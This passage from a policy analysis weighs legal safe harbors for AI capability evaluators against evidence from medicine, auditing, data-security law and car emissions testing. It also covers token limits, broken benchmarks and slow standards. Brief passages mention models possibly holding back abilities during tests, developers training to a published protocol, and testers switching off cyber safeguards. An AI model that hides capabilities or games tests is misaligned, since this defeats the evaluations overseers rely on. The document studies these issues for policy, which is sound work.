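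This suggests a drawback to precise protocols, the kind that would make a safe harbor easiest to use. If a protocol requires only a set number of attempts, an evaluator can stop once it has made them. If the protocol also requires "reasonable investigation of unexpected results", a cautious evaluator may do more than the minimum to be sure of complying. If the protocol requires only "adequate elicitation", the evaluator may see little connection between its effort and its chances in court, and choose not to spend money on more testing.

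A demanding protocol can lead some evaluators to test less. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* presents a model in which raising the standard leads some low-skill auditors to do worse audits. Similarly, if the safe harbor in the worked example protects only extended testing, an evaluator with an X of $2 million finds protection too expensive and does only basic testing. The original safe harbor would have moved that evaluator up to protocol testing.

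Evaluators with more at stake might accept the tougher terms. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised companies will sometimes accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. Without a safe harbor, an evaluator with an X of $6 million has a total cost of at least $220,000, so it would be better off spending $200,000 on extended testing in return for full protection. Lawmakers could therefore ask large evaluators for much more than today's ordinary practice, although the same terms might not attract small ones.

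A safe harbor may also change the fee. In *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye 1993), the price of an audit reflects both the information it provides and the value of being able to claim against the auditor if the work was substandard. A safe harbor reduces the value of that claim, so a client should pay less for the same report. In AI evaluation, though, some of the people who lose the claim are members of the public, who had no part in negotiating the fee.

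### Staying at the edge of the safe harbor

People often adjust their conduct to fit a safe harbor even when the law does not require it. Susan Morse, a law professor who practiced tax law for eight years, saw clients strain to fit within safe harbors they did not need. In the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), she gives the example of lobbyists, who tend to spend exactly $10 on food and drink for an official when they know that nobody will question spending up to that amount. Similarly, the safe harbor in the worked example draws evaluators to protocol testing from both basic and extended testing.

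Morse also describes a case from Texas schools. In 2004 the state education agency told school districts that it would not flag them for a special education audit if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. The threshold may not have caused the whole decline, but the share ended up almost exactly at the limit. The districts avoided audits, but some children may have gone without help they needed.

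A similar pattern could harm evaluators who use better methods than the protocol's. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, warns that people may treat conduct outside a safe harbor as illegal even though the law doesn't say so. The risk is greatest when intermediaries apply the rule, partly because they dislike uncertainty and checking each case is expensive. A developer's lawyers or an insurer might insist on the protocol and reject an evaluator that had replaced outdated tasks with harder ones, so the evaluator could lose work without being sued.

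### More evaluators, and insurance for them

Supporters of safe harbors can object that the worked example assumes someone has already agreed to test the model. Suppose a developer offers $180,000 for an evaluation and X is $5 million. Without a safe harbor, the evaluator's cheapest option costs $200,000 in total, so the evaluator declines. With a safe harbor, the total falls to $100,000 and the evaluator accepts. If nobody else would have taken the job, the safe harbor reduces misses from 100 to 20 per 1,000 models. Even when X is $10 million, protocol testing is better than no test.

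Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) provide a theory for this argument in *Litigation and Regulation*. In their model, firms choose whether to operate and how careful to be, and the firms' work benefits society more than it benefits them. Courts make mistakes, so a firm that did not need extra precautions may still have to pay damages. This risk stops some useful firms from starting. A regulator can encourage them by deciding in advance which firms need no extra precautions and protecting those firms from later lawsuits.

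The best level of protection depends on what happens when the regulator is wrong. In the model, a complete safe harbor is best if the activity would still do more good than harm without the precautions. Otherwise, injured people should still be able to sue, but for reduced damages. For AI, the choice depends on whether a weak evaluation is better than none. It may be better if the developer would have released the AI model without safeguards anyway, but worse if the developer would have kept the safeguards on an untested model and removes them because of a false clean report.

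The model also assumes that the government cannot subsidize the activity. A government that wanted more AI evaluations could pay for them, or require developers to pay, without taking away anyone's right to sue.

The entry argument also depends on X being fairly large. If X is only $50,000, protocol testing has an expected payout of $1,000, and removing it will persuade almost no one to enter the field. If X is $5 million or more, the safe harbor could attract many new evaluators, but it doesn't make those already doing protocol testing more diligent, and it makes those doing more than that less diligent.

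Supporters can answer that averages understate the obstacle, since a new evaluator may be unable to afford even a lawsuit that it wins. Insurance would help, but an insurer needs a rough idea of the chance and size of a claim. Suppose X is $1 million and the insurer covers all of it. The expected claims are $40,000 per evaluation for basic testing and $20,000 for protocol testing. An insurer that cannot tell which kind of testing an evaluator does may charge everyone the higher price or refuse cover. An evaluator that has already paid for full cover also has less reason to do the better test.

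A published protocol gives the insurer a standard to check the evaluator's work against, and the insurer can make compliance a condition of the policy without any new law. Much of this benefit therefore comes from the protocol itself. The safe harbor adds to it by reducing the claims that the insurer has to pay.

Small evaluators may not benefit most from a safe harbor. In *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye 1995), auditors who previously risked all their wealth can limit their liability by incorporating. The least wealthy then leave the market or earn less, while the wealthiest earn more. A plausible reason is that limited liability removes the advantage poorer auditors had from having little to lose. A safe harbor for AI evaluators could likewise attract large accounting firms, which have the most to protect, and leave small research groups with stronger competition.

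## What happened when doctors, auditors and data holders were shielded

Maine has given doctors a safe harbor by statute, and several states have done the same for companies that hold personal data. Financial auditors have had no comparable statute, but researchers have used mock juries to study when following an accounting standard protects them. The strongest evidence on how the law changes professional work comes from states that changed the standard of care for doctors without offering a safe harbor.

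### Maine's unused defense

In 1990 Maine passed a law to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The original bill would have made doctors and their hospitals immune from liability if the doctors followed official standards of practice. The final law gave doctors only an affirmative defense.

Committees of doctors, insurers, other health workers and patients drew up 19 guidelines for anesthesia, radiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynecology. The state licensing board turned them into regulations that took effect in January 1992. One guideline allowed emergency doctors to skip neck X-rays for alert accident victims who had no neck pain or nerve symptoms, because such patients are extremely unlikely to have a fracture. A doctor who followed the guideline and missed a fracture could cite it in court. But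 patients could not use a doctor's failure to follow a guideline as evidence unless the doctor had raised the guideline first.

Doctors liked these terms. *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reports that 90% of anesthesiologists, 93% of emergency physicians, 96% of obstetricians and more than 97% of eligible radiologists enrolled. Yet in eight years no doctor used the defense in court, and legislators had let the project lapse by 2000.

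The main reason was probably that the guidelines covered so little. One of the project's organizers later guessed that they touched only 1% to 2% of medical practice in the state. Emergency medicine had just two, on neck X-rays and transfers between hospitals. Defense lawyers also worried that a doctor who pointed to a checklist would look less caring to a jury than one who explained a difficult judgment. The first doctor to rely on the defense might also have ended up in the state supreme court, testing a law that no judge had interpreted.

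A defense can change behavior even if nobody uses it in court. Doctors might have ordered fewer X-rays because they felt safer, and patients' lawyers might have turned down cases they expected to lose. In *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), GAO, the research agency of the US Congress, tried to measure the effect on defensive medicine but lacked the data. The state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems, and doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently.

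Coverage might be less of a problem for AI evaluators, because a single protocol could cover most of the work of a company that only tests models for hacking ability. But Maine wanted doctors to do fewer tests, while a safe harbor for evaluators is meant to ensure they do enough. So even a clear success in Maine would have shown only that legal protection can persuade professionals to do less.

### Replaying Oregon's malpractice claims

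In Oregon, Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 for *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*. For each claim, reviewers asked whether a medical guideline had applied, whether following it would have prevented the injury, and whether a hypothetical safe harbor would have changed the result.

A safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of the claims. According to KevinMD (2015), a website for physicians, the reviewers could apply a guideline in only half the cases, so coverage was again an obstacle. Another likely reason is that doctors who had followed a recognized guideline were already hard to sue successfully.

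According to an earlier KevinMD article (2014), the percentage reflects three claims that would have changed in the doctor's favor and 14 that would have changed against. The number that change against doctors depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If a guideline becomes the legal standard for both sides, a patient can use it against a doctor who ignored it, but under a one-way rule like Maine's, the patient usually could not.

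The possible benefit to patients was larger. AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the project, describes the full set as 907 claims, 133 of which had an applicable guideline. About 5% of the 907 would never have arisen if clinicians had followed guidelines, and another 9.5% would have ended sooner under a safe harbor. The researchers estimated savings of $4 million for 2008, before the cost of running the scheme.

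The 5% is an upper limit for these guidelines, because it assumes that every clinician would have followed them. If a safe harbor had persuaded a quarter of the clinicians who didn't follow them to do so, it would have prevented only about 1% of the claims. In a survey of more than 2,000 Oregon health care providers, 82% agreed that a safe harbor would lead them to follow guidelines more, and 69% agreed that it would improve patient safety. But self-interest may have influenced their answers, since a safe harbor would also protect them from lawsuits.

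The Oregon study therefore simulated a safe harbor and cannot show how doctors would have responded to a real one. It does suggest that legal protection may matter less than whether people follow the guideline. For AI evaluation, this is encouraging only if the protocol is good. An Oregon reviewer could judge whether following a guideline would have helped in the case of a known injury, but there is no similar file of 907 missed capabilities on which to try out an AI testing protocol.

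### When the standard for doctors changed

In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally judged doctors against the customary practice of other doctors. Some states once used local custom, so a doctor in a region where few patients had a certain test could skip it without being liable. Over several decades, many of these states switched to national custom.

The economist and law professor Michael Frakes used these switches to test whether doctors respond to the legal standard. In a 2013 article, he compared how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures in states that did and did not switch. After a switch, the gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. Patients' health did not measurably change. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes, Frank and Seabury, 2015) found a similar convergence in county surgery rates.

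In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) studied how two reforms affected the quality of care, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. The first reform capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering, which reduces what a careless doctor may have to pay but does not change the standard of care. The second was the switch to judging doctors by national custom, which raised the standard in states where care had been worse than average and arguably lowered it where care had been better.

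The table shows the estimated change in five measures of poor care, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Measure | After a damages cap | After the switch, in states that began with worse care | After the switch, in states that began with better care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
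| Avoidable admissions for conditions that leave doctors little discretion | −0.5% | −54.5% | −1.1% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −1.2% | −40.3% | +11% |

The caps had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures, or on cancer screening. Frakes and Jena explain that when custom is the standard, doctors as a group decide what the law requires of them. The threat of a lawsuit then pushes a doctor to do better than custom only if the doctor fears that the court will misjudge what custom is. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) discusses a review of 37 studies that found greater exposure to liability was not associated with better care.

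Raising the standard seems to have had a much larger effect, though its exact size is uncertain. The estimated fall in avoidable admissions shrinks from 47.4% to 22.3% after adjusting for other differences and trends. States with unusually bad results also tend to improve anyway, but Frakes and Jena found no sign that care in those states was already catching up before the switch. The published version, Frakes and Jena (2016), says cautiously that quality "may improve" when the legal standard is raised.

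The last column may be the most interesting for safe harbors, because critics expect protected AI evaluators to do only the minimum. Doctors in the states with better care could now do less without breaching the standard, but on most measures their patients did no worse.

Doctors differ from evaluators in ways that limit the comparison. Doctors often earn more by providing more care, whereas an evaluator on a fixed fee pays for extra testing itself. Doctors also meet the people whom poor care would hurt. National custom is vague, so a doctor who wanted to do only the legal minimum would have to guess what it was, but a published protocol states the minimum exactly. The study is good evidence that a higher standard can improve the worst work, but only weak evidence that evaluators would keep exceeding a written standard.

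In a newer study, Mushinski and Zahran examined what happens when good practice is changing (summarized in Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?*, 2026). They used US birth records from 1990 to 2002 to track how often women gave birth vaginally after an earlier cesarean section. The main professional body for obstetricians had changed its guidance on this practice. The researchers compared states that used local custom with states that used national custom.

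Doctors under a national standard were slower to adopt innovations that were not yet standard practice, and quicker to adopt them once they were. This is probably because national custom changes only after strong evidence has built up, so a doctor who adopts an innovation early takes a legal risk. If evaluators behave similarly, a protected protocol would spread the techniques it includes and slow the use of those it leaves out.

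American law may now rely less on medical custom. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes a 2024 revision by the American Law Institute that moves toward a broader idea of reasonable care. It is too early to know whether doctors will practice differently.

### Mock juries and auditors

Courts have disagreed about how much protection an auditor gets from following professional standards. Jurors' views matter even though most suits against auditors settle, because lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect.

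In an experiment, Kadous and Mercer (2012), in *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, asked 749 mock jurors to decide whether an auditor had been negligent in approving a client's accounts. The researchers varied whether the accounting standard was precise or imprecise, how aggressive the accounts were (that is, how healthy they made the company look), and what other companies in the industry did. Only the more aggressive version of the accounts broke the precise standard.

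The table shows how verdicts changed when the standard was imprecise and the accounts stayed the same.

| Client's accounts | Compared with the industry | Verdicts against the auditor under the imprecise standard |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive, breaking the precise standard | In line with it | Much less common |
| More aggressive, breaking the precise standard | Out of line with it | Less common, but by a smaller margin |
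| Less aggressive, meeting the precise standard | More aggressive than the norm | More common |
| Less aggressive, meeting the precise standard | No more aggressive than the norm | No increase |

A precise rule protected auditors who complied with it, even when the rest of the industry was more cautious. Without a precise rule, jurors used the industry's practice as a substitute. They reportedly found against the auditor about half the time overall, but less often when the client did what the rest of the industry did.

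The same pattern could appear in a suit against an AI evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each task, while most competitors give it 100. A jury would probably excuse the evaluator if the protocol requires ten attempts, but may blame it for doing less than its competitors if the protocol requires only "adequate elicitation". If the evaluator and all its competitors instead give five attempts, the evaluator has broken a ten-attempt rule, but under an "adequate elicitation" rule its competitors' practice would help to excuse it. Mock jurors seem more willing than Judge Hand was in the tugboat case to let an industry set its own standard.

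Kadous and Mercer's *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* (2016) found a similar split. Under an imprecise standard, jurors second-guessed the auditor more if the client's accounts were conservative and less if they were aggressive. The researchers thought the juries were too lenient in the aggressive case. This makes it harder to argue that vague standards will make professionals more careful.

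Sennetti, in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, ran an experiment with 124 people serving as jurors in a county court. They judged auditors more harshly under a standard based on broad principles than under one based on detailed rules. Hindsight bias affected their answers, but the size of the client's loss did not. By contrast, Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of a failed audit could change the standard of care that jurors applied. If Kadous is right, an evaluator in a catastrophe case might face a tougher standard than one that did identical work before a minor incident. If the evaluator in the catastrophe case had followed a precise protocol, its lawyers could cite that in its defense.

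In a 2012 study of real lawsuits, Donelson and colleagues found that companies were less likely to face class actions over misstatements if the relevant accounting standard was based on detailed rules. Those rules may have left plaintiffs' lawyers less to argue about.

These experiments all tested how well a standard protects people after something has gone wrong. None measured how hard auditors work when they expect protection, so the jury results are still compatible with the theory that a slightly vague standard encourages extra effort. An auditor who fears an unpredictable jury might do more work, or might only make the client's accounts look like everyone else's.

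### Ohio's data security law and its successors

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is closer to what AI evaluators want. It gives companies an affirmative defense against tort claims, such as negligence, that allege poor security led to a data breach. To use it, a company must have a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or the international ISO 27000 series. Companies in regulated industries such as health care can rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them.

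How much a company must do depends on its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. The law also says that it does not set a minimum security standard, so a company is not liable merely because it fails to qualify. In this respect the law resembles Maine's one-way rule.

When a framework's publisher issues a final revision, companies have one year to conform to it. NIST published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2024, so an Ohio company that used the previous version, from April 2018, could keep its defense until February 2025 without changing anything. By then the older guidance was nearly seven years old, although the framework describes broad goals, such as detecting intrusions, that go out of date more slowly than a list of technical tests.

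Other states have copied the idea with different rewards and conditions.

| State and year | What the company gets | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | An affirmative defense | A recognized framework or other reasonable security program. The company loses the defense if it knew of a threat, did not act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Protection from punitive damages | A recognized framework, with six months to adopt revisions |
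| Iowa, 2023 | An affirmative defense | A recognized framework, much as in Ohio |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Protection from class actions over a cybersecurity incident | No framework required, but no protection for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | Protection from punitive damages | Fewer than 250 employees, and security measures that become more demanding with size |

Utah's exception would matter in the version of the hospital case where the January transcripts showed the model stopping one step short of a break-in. Under a rule like Utah's, an evaluator could not ignore a known danger and then rely on the protocol for protection. Tennessee's law is closer to the immunity in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because the protection does not depend on following any standard. Data breaches often cause each victim only a small loss, so victims may have no practical way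 to sue except as a group.

Florida's legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it because he said it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect consumers' data.

There is little evidence on who was right. No well-known study has measured whether these laws led more companies to adopt a framework, or reduced breaches or lawsuits. Researchers could compare Ohio with other states before and after 2018, as Frakes did with doctors. But a national company normally runs one security program, so a change in one state's law might barely change that program, or might change it for customers in every state. Insurers and large customers also ask for recognized frameworks regardless of the law. The number of reported breaches is a poor measure too, since a company with better monitoring may report more.

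By late 2026, the debate had moved to Congress, where some senators proposed the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. The bill would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to take enforcement action against them, according to *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. Ohio's defense is narrower because it applies to tort suits.

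EPIC calls the proposal dangerous, partly because new AI systems have rapidly increased the number of software flaws being discovered. Companies could use the same fact to argue for protection, since even a careful company is more likely to suffer a breach when attackers have more flaws to exploit. But the faster new flaws appear, the weaker the evidence that a company complying with last year's framework has adequate security now. A safe harbor for AI evaluators involves the same tension, because evaluators most want protection when testing methods are changing quickly, which is also when following a protocol is the weakest evidence of good work.

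### Why AI evaluation is a harder case

Failures are easier to see in all three fields than in AI evaluation. Even in medicine, though, *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* describes injuries from poor care as common but seldom pursued, partly because negligence is hard to detect, and some patients sue just to find out whether it occurred. But hospitals record deaths and complications whether or not anyone sues, which let Frakes and Jena measure the quality of care.

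Auditors' mistakes can come to light when a company corrects its published accounts. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, used these corrections to estimate how often audited accounts contained material errors. They found the rate since 2007 low compared with the 5% often used as a threshold for audit risk, but their estimate leaves out errors that nobody found. Every state requires companies to notify people affected by a data breach, but a company has to discover the breach first.

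A capability that an evaluator missed may leave no trace of this kind. The closest equivalent to a corrected set of accounts would be a second test of the same model with better methods, and nobody does this routinely. Lawmakers who introduced a safe harbor for AI evaluators might therefore be unable to tell, even years later, whether testing had improved. Maine had the same difficulty with the number of X-rays doctors ordered, which is much easier to measure.

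Good practice also changes more slowly in the other fields than in AI evaluation. CRICO's *Clinical Guidelines for Obstetrical Services* (2026), written for hospitals and practices that buy malpractice insurance from CRICO, date from 1988 and have been revised 12 times since, about once every three years. In the hospital case, a new form of training overturned the January result within six months. If the protocol's publisher had added that training in July and given evaluators a year to adopt it, as Ohio does with security frameworks, evaluators could have left it out until the following July without losing protection.

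The study of births after cesarean sections is more relevant to AI than its narrow subject suggests. Obstetricians under a national standard held back only on innovations that were not yet standard practice, which are a small part of the work in a slow-moving specialty. But in AI evaluation, the newest methods may be the most likely to find a dangerous ability.

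## How a protected protocol falls behind better testing

A protocol can include only the methods its authors know about. Suppose a standards body had begun drafting a protocol for hacking tests in mid-2025 and capped each attempt at a task at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit would have looked sensible, because many models at the time stalled early and more computing mostly added cost.

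If the drafting took 18 months, the protocol would come out at the end of 2026. A legislature could then make compliance a complete defense, and developers and insurers would start asking for the test by name. By then the protocol's token limit would be badly out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the testing company Irregular to rerun some of their private hacking tasks with far more computing. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. An evaluator that allowed 50 million tokens would do up to 20 times as much computing as the protocol required, but would get the same legal protection as a rival that stopped at 2.5 million.

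The extra computing is fairly cheap. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. An evaluator might pay that for the sake of its reputation. But a longer test is also more likely to find something the client would rather not hear, which may deter the evaluator more than the cost. Inventing a new test also costs much more than running an old one for longer.

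### How much more a better test finds

Scores rise over time partly because newer models are more capable, so to measure what elicitation adds, researchers have to keep the model the same and change the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models and five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They raised the token limits, had each model summarize its earlier work when it ran out of memory, and let it submit new answers after the first.

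The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two columns of gains overlap, so they do not add up.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain from going beyond the usual limit | Gain from submitting more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
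| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The last column counts a model as successful if any of its answers was right. That is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less fair for medical or biological advice, where a novice may not be able to pick out the correct answer.

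The harm from a fixed token limit depends on how high the limit is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain above the highest limits in common use, so a protocol with a 16-million-token limit would have missed very little on SWE-Bench Pro, while one with a 1-million-token limit would have missed a lot.

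For hacking, nobody has found a token limit beyond which models stop improving. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on such tasks were still improving at 50 million. No model could break into one of AISI's simulated company networks, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the limit reached at least 30 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit hides the most serious abilities first. An evaluator in the hospital case that stopped at 2.5 million tokens could follow its protocol perfectly and report that the model could not complete an attack on a network.

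AISI also expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased its time horizon for hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. With the limit fixed at 2.5 million, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizons double every 4.7 months. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so raising the limit for one model revealed as much extra ability as about a year of progress between models.

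Evidence about better tools is less precise. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a 2024 observation by Apollo Research that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with a better setup. Evaluators also use adversarial elicitation, trying to get past a model's refusals or draw out an ability it may be holding back. McFadyen and colleagues used only simple methods that anyone could reproduce, and they present their results as a lower bound. A determined team could probably get more out of the same models.

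### How fast tests wear out

A protocol may also rely on tasks that stop working as tests. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that expert engineers had screened for errors. It became a standard measure of coding ability, and OpenAI tracked progress in that ability under its own safety framework. The company stopped reporting the scores in February 2026.

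OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many problems are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct answers, for example because a solution did not use a function name that was not in the problem. The best score was already 80.9%, close to the most a model could achieve without luck or having seen the answers. Second, some models had seen material from the benchmark in training, because the problems came from public code that developers use for that purpose. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some original problems or solutions.

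In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but by July it had withdrawn that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and notes that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a regulator had written the February advice into a protected protocol, the protocol would have been out of date in about five months.

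These faults affect an evaluator's liability in different ways. A check that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which can make an evaluator miss a capability. Leaked solutions make the model look stronger. A test that has become too easy doesn't make the evaluator miss a capability, because the model passes and the evaluator reports that it has the ability. But the score doesn't show how much further the model could go. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score gives readers no reason to think the model is safe, but they can't tell from it what else the model could do. In a separate test on newer flaws, the model found two previously unknown flaws by itself.

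A model beat AISI's hardest hacking test the first time it was used. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weakness for a model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the result reflects progress between models. The conditions also favored the models, because AISI's setup had a configuration error and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. At that price, 12 runs cost about $2,000, while the network took a team five months to build, so most of the expense of keeping up lies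 in making new tests.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has the same problem with software work. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the larger collection, the upper end of its estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times, but METR still considered the estimate very uncertain. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was describing the abilities used in AI research as getting harder to measure.

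### How long standards take

Official AI testing standards come mainly from NIST, the international bodies ISO and IEC, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. NIST can work fairly quickly, especially when it has a deadline.

| Document | Start | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Request for public comments, July 2021 | Final version, January 2023 | 18 months |
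| NIST's profile of generative AI risks | Presidential order, October 2023 | Final version, July 2024 | 9 months |
| NIST's guidelines on misuse of powerful models | First public draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 | 6 months between drafts |
| CEN and CENELEC's standards for the EU AI Act | European Commission request, May 2023 | First draft standard out for formal comment, October 2025 | 29 months |

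The European standards were due in April 2025. In November 2025, the Commission was worried enough about the delay to propose postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The NIST document closest to a testing protocol covers automated benchmark tests of language models, and its first draft appeared only in January 2026.

ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. On that timetable, a standard proposed when OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified would come out in August 2027, a year and a half after OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. ISO and IEC published guidelines on testing AI-based systems in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and a broader specification in 2025.

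The comparison is a little unfair to the standards bodies. Most of these documents set out general practices, such as recording how a test was done, which can stay useful for years. None of them specifies a set of hacking tasks and a token limit. But that kind of detail makes a safe harbor easy to apply, so lawmakers will tend to choose a detailed protocol, which goes out of date quickly.

### The European car test

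Until 2017, European regulators measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory test of about 20 minutes on rollers. Its acceleration was gentler than in much real driving. Manufacturers could also lower their results within the rules, for instance by starting with a fully charged battery and leaving the air conditioning off.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official results with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines. In 2001 cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory, and by the mid-2010s they emitted about 40% more. Official emissions had fallen substantially over those years, but much of the improvement existed only in the test. Most of this was legal, unlike Volkswagen's software, which detected when a car was being tested for other pollutants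 and reduced those emissions during the test.

The EU began to introduce a longer and more realistic laboratory test in September 2017. The new test at first removed most of the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption. The gap then widened from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to about 14% for those registered in 2022, according to ICCT estimates based on reports from German drivers. Some of the early improvement may have been tactical, since high test results in the first years would have made manufacturers' later targets easier to meet.

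For nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, regulators also added a test on public roads with portable equipment. Before that, the ICCT had measured 15 modern diesel cars, which emitted on average about seven times the legal limit. Diesels approved under the road test came much closer to the limit. Moving the test out of the laboratory seems to have worked better than improving the laboratory procedure, because manufacturers could no longer tune a car to one known sequence of speeds.

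Carmakers are more like AI developers than evaluators, because they design the product being tested. Developers could train a model on a published protocol's tasks or learn which abilities the protocol overlooks. Researchers could use drivers' fuel purchases to measure the gap between tested and actual fuel use year after year, without the manufacturers' help, and regulators still took more than a decade to replace the test. A similar gap is harder to track in AI, where nobody has an equivalent record of what models could have done with better elicitation.

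### Who pays for a better method

In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), the law professors Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue that accident law already discourages new safety methods. Courts often judge care by custom, so someone whose new technology fails lacks the ready defense available to someone who used the usual one. Courts can reject a trade's custom, as the tugboat case shows, but a defendant can't count on a court doing so in its favor.

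A safe harbor would strengthen this effect. Suppose an evaluator could develop a new method for $300,000. The method adds $20,000 to the cost of each evaluation and reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability from 20% to 5%. One model in ten has the ability, and the evaluator expects to pay $5 million for each miss. The method saves the evaluator $75,000 per evaluation in expected damages, or $55,000 after the extra cost. Over ten evaluations, the evaluator gains $550,000, which more than covers the development cost. If the old protocol provides complete protection, the evaluator saves nothing and spends $500,000 over the same ten evaluations.

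A small evaluator whose expected payout is $50,000 per miss would save only $750 per evaluation, so the safe harbor would not affect whether it developed the method.

The state-of-the-art defense treats inventors of new testing methods better. Once a new method was accessible, other evaluators would have to use it to keep the defense, so the inventor could sell them training or software. But the defense could also reward evaluators as a group for neglecting research, as the New Jersey court feared with asbestos companies.

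A harsher rule would avoid that problem by judging work with hindsight. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Omri Ben-Shahar, 1998) examines this idea for manufacturers. Applied to the hospital case, it would make the January evaluator pay because a second team found the ability in July, even if no one could have found it in January. Evaluators would have a reason to search for new techniques, but they would also be liable for missing discoveries they had little chance of making first. A small company might do no extra research and accept the risk of bankruptcy, or stop testing the most dangerous models. Hindsight liability makes more sense for a large developer, which has the money to do the research and access to its own model.

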